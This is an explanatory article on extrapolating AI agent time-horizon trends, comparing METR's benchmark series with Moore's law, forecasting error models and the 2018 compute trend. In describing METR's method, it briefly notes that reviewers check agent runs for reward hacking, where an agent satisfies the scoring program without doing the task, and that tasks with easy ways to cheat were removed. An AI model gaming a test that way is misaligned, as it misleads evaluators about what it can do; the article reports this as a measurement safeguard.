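# Extrapolating AI Capability and Autonomy Trends in the Manner of Moore's Law

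## What extrapolating AI progress means

Extrapolating AI progress means fitting a curve to measurements of past AI systems and extending it to future systems. The best-known measurement is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can finish alone. An agent here is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. This length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Forecasters extend the curve to estimate when agents will manage work that takes a person a week, a month or a year.

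People often compare this line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. AI Digest's popular explainer *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* makes the comparison in its title, and the New York Times has made it too. The comparison is appealing because Moore's law held for decades and chip makers could plan around it. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that transistors are physical things an engineer can count, while the length of task an agent can handle is a statistical estimate from test results. Two competent statisticians can get different estimates from the same results.

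### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Written in terms of doublings:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start, and D is the doubling time. When t equals D, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. After three doubling times, it has grown eightfold. If D is seven months, an agent that starts with one-hour tasks would reach eight-hour tasks after 21 months and 64-hour tasks after 42.

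Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/D, a straight line in t with slope 1/D. Charts of AI progress therefore usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this axis, and a change of pace appears as a bend. On a linear axis, the early values sit near the bottom and the latest ones rise steeply, whatever the pace.

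To get the doubling time D from data, an analyst takes the base-2 logarithm of each measurement, fits a straight line to the results against release date, and takes the reciprocal of the slope. With natural logarithms, D is ln 2 divided by the slope. Suppose the fitted line passes through 15 minutes at the start of January 2024 and 4 hours at the start of May 2026. That is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings, in 28 months, so D is seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies this method to several series and gives a doubling time of 5.3 months for the computation used to train leading models, and 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8) for the length of task that AI completes with 80% success.

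If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up but its slope doesn't change. The doubling time can therefore be fairly well known even when each individual value is very uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found this pattern after reworking the best-known AI series to include the uncertainty in its human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error shifted the individual values by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

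A constant error still shifts the date when the line reaches a given level. A tenfold overestimate shifts it by about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at a seven-month doubling time. An error that grows with task length is worse because it changes the line's slope.

### The time horizon

The series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success against human time.

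One of the tasks is to write a Python script that converts data from one format into another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most capable models when it was released in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, so its predicted chance of success on a task of about this length was a little under half. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon, the same measure at an 80% chance of success, was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

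The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Many people mistake it for the length of time an agent can run unattended, but the agent's own running time is not part of the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that wrote the conversion script in ten minutes would get credit for a 56-minute task, and one that worked on it for thirty hours and got it wrong would get no credit. Repeating a task does not make it count as a longer one. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could split them.

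"Half the time" is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone deciding which tasks to hand over, such a model is quite different from one that is unreliable at everything, but the two could have the same horizon.

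### Three claims that people run together

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph", a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson took up in a list of myths about it. Much of the over-reading comes from treating three claims as one:

1. Past progress fits a regular curve.
2. The curve will continue.
3. Reaching a given point on the curve means having a particular ability in the real world.

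The abstract of the 2025 paper contains all of them and keeps them distinct. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling about every seven months since 2019. They write that, if the results generalise to real-world software work, extending the trend predicts that AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Without the "if" and the word "extending", this would sound like a single finding about 2030.

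The claim that time horizons have grown exponentially so far is well supported. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, note that it does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so exponential growth is not built into it. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, many individual estimates changed, but METR (2026) reported in its January update that the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, still between six and seven months.

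A good exponential fit doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a levelling-off curve to its data, since with only the early part of the curve, small changes in the measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

So far the old rate has instead underestimated progress. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 2019–2025 rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed 24, to allow for a possible speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after its predecessor and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have given 6.4. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities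 (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative.

One model is weak evidence that the pace has changed. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.4 hours predicted by the old trend. But models since 2024 tend to lie above the old trend line, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, puts their doubling time at around 3.5 months. If that is right, a forecaster who described the past correctly and extended it would have underestimated the rate of progress by a factor of two.

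Even if the curve continues, AI will probably be able to automate much less work than its time horizon seems to suggest. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human timings come from people new to the problem, who are slower than an employee who knows the code. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than most work, with a success criterion that a computer can check. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, added in a note for METR (2026) that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

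*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results from a new set of tasks that are longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

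Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use on their own internal work. Naam found that the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had no direct METR measurements for these models and converted the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres.

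Forecasters could correct for such a ratio if it were stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about three years if the doubling time were seven months, and by less than two years if it were four. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case no fixed correction would work.

The meaning of a time horizon is even less clear when the horizon is very long. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. Kwa concedes in a note for METR that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involve going back and forth with a human.

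One can extend the trend line without making further claims. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects when the horizon will reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth (167 hours) and a workyear (2,000 hours). It presents these dates as conditional on the fitted trend continuing and states that they are not a forecast that AI will replace software products.

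### Who relies on the trends

Some AI companies need the past rate of progress as a baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and when AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Applying this rule requires a reliable estimate of the earlier rate, but not a forecast for 2030.

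It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company has crossed such a threshold. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

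Forecasters must either assume the curve will continue or have a theory of how it will change. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a regularly updated model of when AI will reach various milestones. Kwa warns that the model's results depend heavily on one parameter, which determines whether each further doubling takes more or less effort than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

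Governments and their advisers mostly care about what a given level would mean in practice, which is where the evidence is weakest. METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks, and state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, recommends time horizons as one indicator among several. It advises policymakers to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to plan around a single date, and to decide in advance which observations would force a rethink. Its example is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. A government that adopted this trigger would still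 have to decide whether a benchmark result is enough or whether the system must finish such a project in a real business.

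## What the history of technology says about trend forecasts

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points and extended it ten years. The points covered 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He plotted the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. Such a number exists because adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the number at about 50 and noted that it had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". His line reached 65,000 components in 1975.

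Moore's forecast proved quite accurate, but Mollick's (2006) history of the law gives some reasons to be less impressed. Moore had inside knowledge, and his last data point was a product that Fairchild was still developing. When Moore redrew the graph in 1975, he also left a gap between 1965 and 1968, because he could not find chips from those years that came close to what factories could make. The chips that did exist would have fallen below the line. Leaving them out was defensible, since Moore wanted to chart the frontier of production. But Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without that context, and his readers saw smooth, unbroken growth.

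Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips grew about 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, such as wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chip area and line width to keep improving at the same pace, but designers were running out of wasted space to eliminate, and he thought cleverness could add only another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

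Moore got the doubling time right, but partly for the wrong reason. His estimate assumed that a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, would succeed. It packed components almost as densely as was practical, but it failed because it was sensitive to natural background radiation. According to Mollick, growth slowed almost at once instead of over several years, so chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast, but the doubling time settled near two years. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of 26 months.

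Moore's Law has lasted partly because its definition has changed. Engineers applied it first to the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, then to the density of memory chips, and later to the transistor counts and speed of processors. Mollick regards it as several laws that replaced one another.

### What kept the trend going

Chip makers' belief in the trend helped it to continue. Firms planned production around the expected pace, and those that missed it lost out to competitors. Mollick's main example is the market for memory chips around 1980. Production costs fell quickly with volume, so the first firms to sell a new generation could undercut later entrants. Most American firms delayed their 64K chips while they worked on innovations that would also serve the next generation. Mollick argues that in earlier years the whole generation of chips would have been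 late. But Japanese firms, fresh from a government-subsidised research programme, upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before the Americans. From then on, a firm could lose its market by being slow or by trying to jump too far ahead.

The industry also had written plans. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes how a 1974 set of rules for shrinking transistors became a roadmap for chip makers, with a new generation about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and then every two years. Formal national roadmaps followed. A common schedule lets makers of manufacturing equipment and processor designers aim for the same date. It is hard to say how much of the regularity came from this coordination, because there was no chip industry without roadmaps for comparison.

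Steady progress also took a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of that in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years to double chip density, which the industry did in two.

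Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of this work, objects to treating constant exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is no surprise that it would take more people. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder" in the title, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. Density kept growing at a steady exponential rate while the industry kept hiring, and anyone extending the trend had to judge whether the hiring would continue.

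### Transistor counts and useful speed

Moore's law is about the number of transistors, while most buyers of computers wanted speed. For about three decades they got both, thanks to a regularity called Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard and his colleagues observed in 1974 that as transistors shrink, their power density stays constant, because voltage and current fall in proportion to length (Rambus' *Looking beyond Dennard scaling* has a short account). The arithmetic starts from the formula for switching power, which Hennessy (2020) gives in a lecture on the future of processors:

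P = f · C · V²

Here f is the clock frequency, C the capacitance and V the voltage. If engineers shrink every length by a factor of k, capacitance and voltage each fall by the same factor, and the frequency can rise by it. Power per transistor is then multiplied by k · (1/k) · (1/k²) = 1/k². The area of a transistor also falls by a factor of k², so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. With k = 1.4, designers can fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without using more power.

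If the voltage can't fall, power per transistor is multiplied by k · (1/k) = 1, so it stays the same. Twice as many transistors in the same area then produce twice the heat, unless designers limit the clock speed.

Dennard scaling ended between about 2005 and 2007. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two limits. Engineers had difficulty reducing the voltage below one volt, and significant current leaked through the transistor's insulating layer once it was less than seven atoms thick. Clock frequencies stopped rising in 2007. *The Future of Microprocessors* reports that processor performance had earlier grown 1,000-fold in 20 years, doubling every two years, and describes energy efficiency as the new limit.

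Transistor counts kept growing. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, but this only helps with work that programmers can divide among the cores. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of a program has to run in sequence, extra cores can make it at most 1/s times faster. A program that is 10% sequential can therefore run at most ten times faster. Hennessy gives Amdahl's law as the reason the "easy" multicore era ended too.

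A forecaster in 2004 who extended the trend in transistor counts by ten years would have predicted later counts fairly well, but would have been badly wrong to use the same trend to predict the speed of an ordinary program. The forecaster could not have foreseen this error from the transistor data. A benchmark trend in AI could mislead forecasters in the same way if it continues after its link to useful work has weakened.

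### Tests on many technologies

People remember Moore's law partly because it succeeded, so it is a biased sample of one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested trend forecasts on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

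They tested six formulas. The generalised form of Moore's law has cost falling exponentially with time, t:

cost = B · e^(−at)

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling with cumulative production, x:

cost = B · x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law did almost as well because production in most of these industries also grew roughly exponentially. Substituting x = e^(gt) into Wright's law gives cost = B · e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

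If production stops growing, costs keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but fall more slowly under Wright's law. Data from a period of steady growth can't show which law is right. AI forecasters have a similar difficulty, because spending and computing power have grown exponentially throughout the period covered by the trends they extrapolate.

A good fit to past data was also a poor guide to how well a formula would forecast. One of the six formulas, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. It fitted the existing data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

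Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average change per year, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. An analyst who fits an ordinary straight line assumes that the technology returns to the line after a lucky year. In a random walk, a lucky year has a permanent effect, because next year's change starts from wherever this year ended.

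To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst averages the last m yearly changes, multiplies by τ and adds the result to the latest value. The forecast will miss partly because of future shocks, which add up to a variance of K²τ. It will also miss because the average of m changes is only an estimate of the true drift. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the parts gives:

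variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast three years ahead, the formula gives these values:

| Past changes (m) | Future shocks | Error in the slope | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3K² | 1.5K² | 4.5K² | 2.1K |
| 2 | 3K² | 4.5K² | 7.5K² | 2.7K |

Uncertainty about the slope accounts for a third of the forecast variance with six past changes and 60% with two. Transistor prices had a K of 0.24 and fell at a rate that implies a 4.5-fold drop in three years. Two standard deviations around that forecast is a factor of about 2.8 in either direction with six past changes and about 3.7 with two.

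Both figures understate the expected error because they assume that K is known exactly. The analyst usually has to estimate K from the same few changes, and Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by a further (m−1)/(m−3). For m = 6 this factor is 5/3, which raises 4.5 to 7.5. For m = 2, or three data points, the expected squared error has no finite value.

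Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A likely reason is that shocks persist, so one good year tends to follow another. A version of the model that included this persistence matched the errors well. Longer records gave better forecasts. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

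Farmer and Lafond's results are encouraging for trend forecasting, but they apply only to technologies that keep improving. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of the record would not have known which ones to remove.

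Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest of the 53. The logarithm of its cost fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with shocks almost as large (K = 0.83). A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year on the same logarithmic scale. The comparison is loose because a time horizon measures task length, not cost, but it puts AI outside the range of speeds on which anyone has tested these methods.

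### The 2018 trend in training compute

One well-measured exponential trend in AI stopped holding soon after it was published. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. A two-year doubling time would have given a sevenfold increase.

Training compute is closer to a transistor count than to a test score. OpenAI estimated it either by counting the operations from a model's published design or by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and an assumed rate of use, aiming to be within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). A 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet puts AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the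 top of the series in late 2017, at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. It also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

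OpenAI's post put the hardware for the largest runs at single-digit millions of dollars and the world's total hardware budget at a trillion dollars a year. A 3.4-month doubling time means that computation grows 11.5-fold per year. If chips gave twice as much computation per dollar every two years, spending would still have to grow about eightfold a year. At that rate, the cost of hardware for a single training run would rise from $5 million to a trillion dollars in less than six years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) raised the problem of affordability within two months of the post.

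The trend ended well before that limit. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. At the 3.4-month doubling time, training compute would have grown more than 400-fold over those 30 months. Growth later picked up, and for the decade from 2012 to 2022 the doubling time was about 5.7 months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives 5.3 months in 2026.

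The difference between doubling times of 3.4 and 5.3 months compounds quickly. From May 2018 to November 2026, a 3.4-month doubling time gives 30 doublings, or a billion-fold increase, and a 5.3-month doubling time gives 19, or about 600,000-fold. Extending the 2018 line to the present would have overestimated growth by a factor of more than a thousand from the slope alone.

Spending on AI compute is still rising steeply in 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, doubling about every 8.4 months, while the cost of leading systems doubled roughly every year. More spending and faster systems don't translate directly into larger training runs. Epoch AI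 estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs for its released models.

Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics. But the 2018 trend came mostly from a rapid increase, from a very low level, in what companies would pay. A forecaster could have inferred from hardware economics that the trend had to slow down, but not that it would slow within months.

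### How far the comparison with chips goes

Engineers can count transistors and training operations, but researchers can only estimate a time horizon from test results. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a long AI data series has to join results from different tests.

AI companies compete at least as hard as the memory-chip makers of 1980 did, which may keep up the pace of progress in a similar way. But unlike the chip industry, they have no shared roadmap that sets a target time horizon for each year and lets suppliers prepare for it. The decades-long run of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that an AI trend will last as long.

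Farmer and Lafond's error formula carries over better to AI because it doesn't depend on roadmaps or on a particular technology. The time-horizon record since 2019 contains six or seven yearly changes, and the faster period since 2024 contains about two. A forecaster who switches to the recent rate may have a more up-to-date slope, but error in that slope contributes about three times as much variance to the forecast. If progress is a random walk, testing more models from the same two years would not reduce this error, because the estimated slope depends only on the first and last points.

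## Benchmark measurement: the time-horizon trend

Each point on METR's time-horizon chart is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, according to a curve fitted to a thousand or more task attempts. METR then estimates the doubling time by fitting a trend to these lengths against the models' release dates.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues describe the first suite, TH1, which had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, whose research-engineering problems all count as eight hours long. The other 66 were single steps of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. METR wrote these because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer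 than a minute, so it could not have measured models from before 2023 without shorter tasks.

The longer tasks look more like projects. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors. A computer program scores each attempt. When the score is continuous, METR sets the pass mark at the level people reached, so an agent that gets most of the way there fails.

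METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt it, with bonuses for success and speed. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts for TH1, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and ErnestScribbler questions METR's choice to leave out the times of the failed attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

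The agents get the same tools as the people. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. METR ran each agent about eight times per task in 2025 and now runs it six times. Reviewers then look for reward hacking and correct the scores. Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

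METR does little to adapt its scaffolds to individual models, so Kwa and colleagues regard their results as a reasonable lower bound. More than 80% of the successful runs also cost less than a tenth of what a human engineer would have charged, so spending more on each attempt might yield a longer horizon from the same model.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

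Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at a 50% chance of success and about 1.39 at 80%. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. Fitting the model means choosing the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

Some tasks are very similar, such as crosswords of different sizes. To keep large families of similar tasks from dominating, METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so four similar tasks count as much as two unrelated ones. METR (2026) writes the curve in terms of the horizon h instead of α, which is equivalent, with α = β · log₂ h.

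To find the 50% horizon, set the left side to zero. This gives log₂ t = α/β, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Take an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6:

| Human time | log₂ t | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |

The model's 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. Setting the left side to 1.39 gives log₂ t = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 4.7, so the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the typical ratio Kwa and colleagues found. Models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. A second model with α = 8.4 and β = 1.2 would also have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, but its curve is twice as steep, so its 80% horizon would be almost an hour.

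Finally, METR fits a straight line by ordinary least squares to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out. It gets its confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which samples task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and repeats the calculation on each new sample. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their trend.

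If the sample happens to include unusually hard two-hour tasks, every model's measured horizon falls, so "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" reports more confidence in the slope than in any individual horizon. But the bootstrap treats the human task times as exact, so errors in those times don't widen the confidence intervals.

### What the 2025 paper found

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 (11 according to the paper's closing summary). They found that the 50% time horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, and that the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizons, at 59 minutes for 50% and about 15 minutes for 80%.

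The time humans took to complete a task was a good but imperfect guide to how hard it was for AI. A regression of the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation between tasks. Much of the remaining variation was shared across models, which tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

The researchers began with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and no tasks of 30 seconds or less. The doubling time was about six months, but it fell to about three months when they left out the only two models from 2023. They concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. Partly for this reason, they wrote the short tasks and tested older models to establish a longer trend.

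A line fitted only to models from 2023 onwards, using only the longer tasks, has a doubling time of 191 days. Extended backwards as a check, it roughly matches the horizons of the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is fairly good evidence that the trend did not come from tuning the tasks to the models, since METR wrote all the short tasks before seeing any AI attempts at them. However, the short and longer tasks may not be on quite the same scale, because success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where one collection ends and the other begins.

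Kwa and colleagues also tested whether progress was slower on tasks that resemble ordinary work. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having to coordinate in real time or use a limited resource carefully. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But for both the messier and the cleaner half of tasks under an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since the start of 2023.

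Models did worse on messier tasks, but their performance on those tasks did not improve visibly more slowly. This is reassuring only for the range of messiness in the suite, which includes nothing as messy as writing a research paper.

A smaller experiment used five real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with their horizons for task lengths based on the contractors' times, but lower than predicted for task lengths based on the maintainers' times. At those ratios, an eight-hour horizon based on contractors' times could correspond to between about half an hour and an hour and a half of a maintainer's time. Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, but they show how much a horizon depends on whose time METR measures.

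To see what had improved, the researchers sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The older model often got stuck in a loop, and a model stuck in a loop can't finish a long task. A model that detects its mistakes can get through many more steps. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

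The paper projected when the horizon would reach one month, which it defined as 167 working hours. Getting there from o1's horizon of 39 minutes requires eight doublings. At 218 days each, the rate in the paper's simplest calculation, they would take 4.8 years from o1's release, until late 2029. Doubling times twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years.

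Random variation in the tasks, runs, models, human times and fitting choices gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. If progress instead followed the trend from 2024 onwards, there was a 50% chance that the date would fall in 2027 or early 2028. Kwa and colleagues were less confident in this faster trend, which was based on six models. They also warned that neither forecast accounted for future changes in the growth rate or for differences between the tasks and real work, which they considered the largest sources of uncertainty.

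### The revised suite of January 2026

By the end of 2025 the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks in TH1, and METR revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. To check the effect, it ran five models on both systems and found only small differences in their horizons.

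The doubling time now depended heavily on where the data started:

| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks because METR did not retest the first three models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) on the new suite. Both columns use the old estimates for them.

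The rate since 2023 increased because the revision lowered the estimated horizons at the start of that period and raised them at the end. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and a later version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. Over the 32 months from the original GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old estimates and 6.5 times on the new ones.

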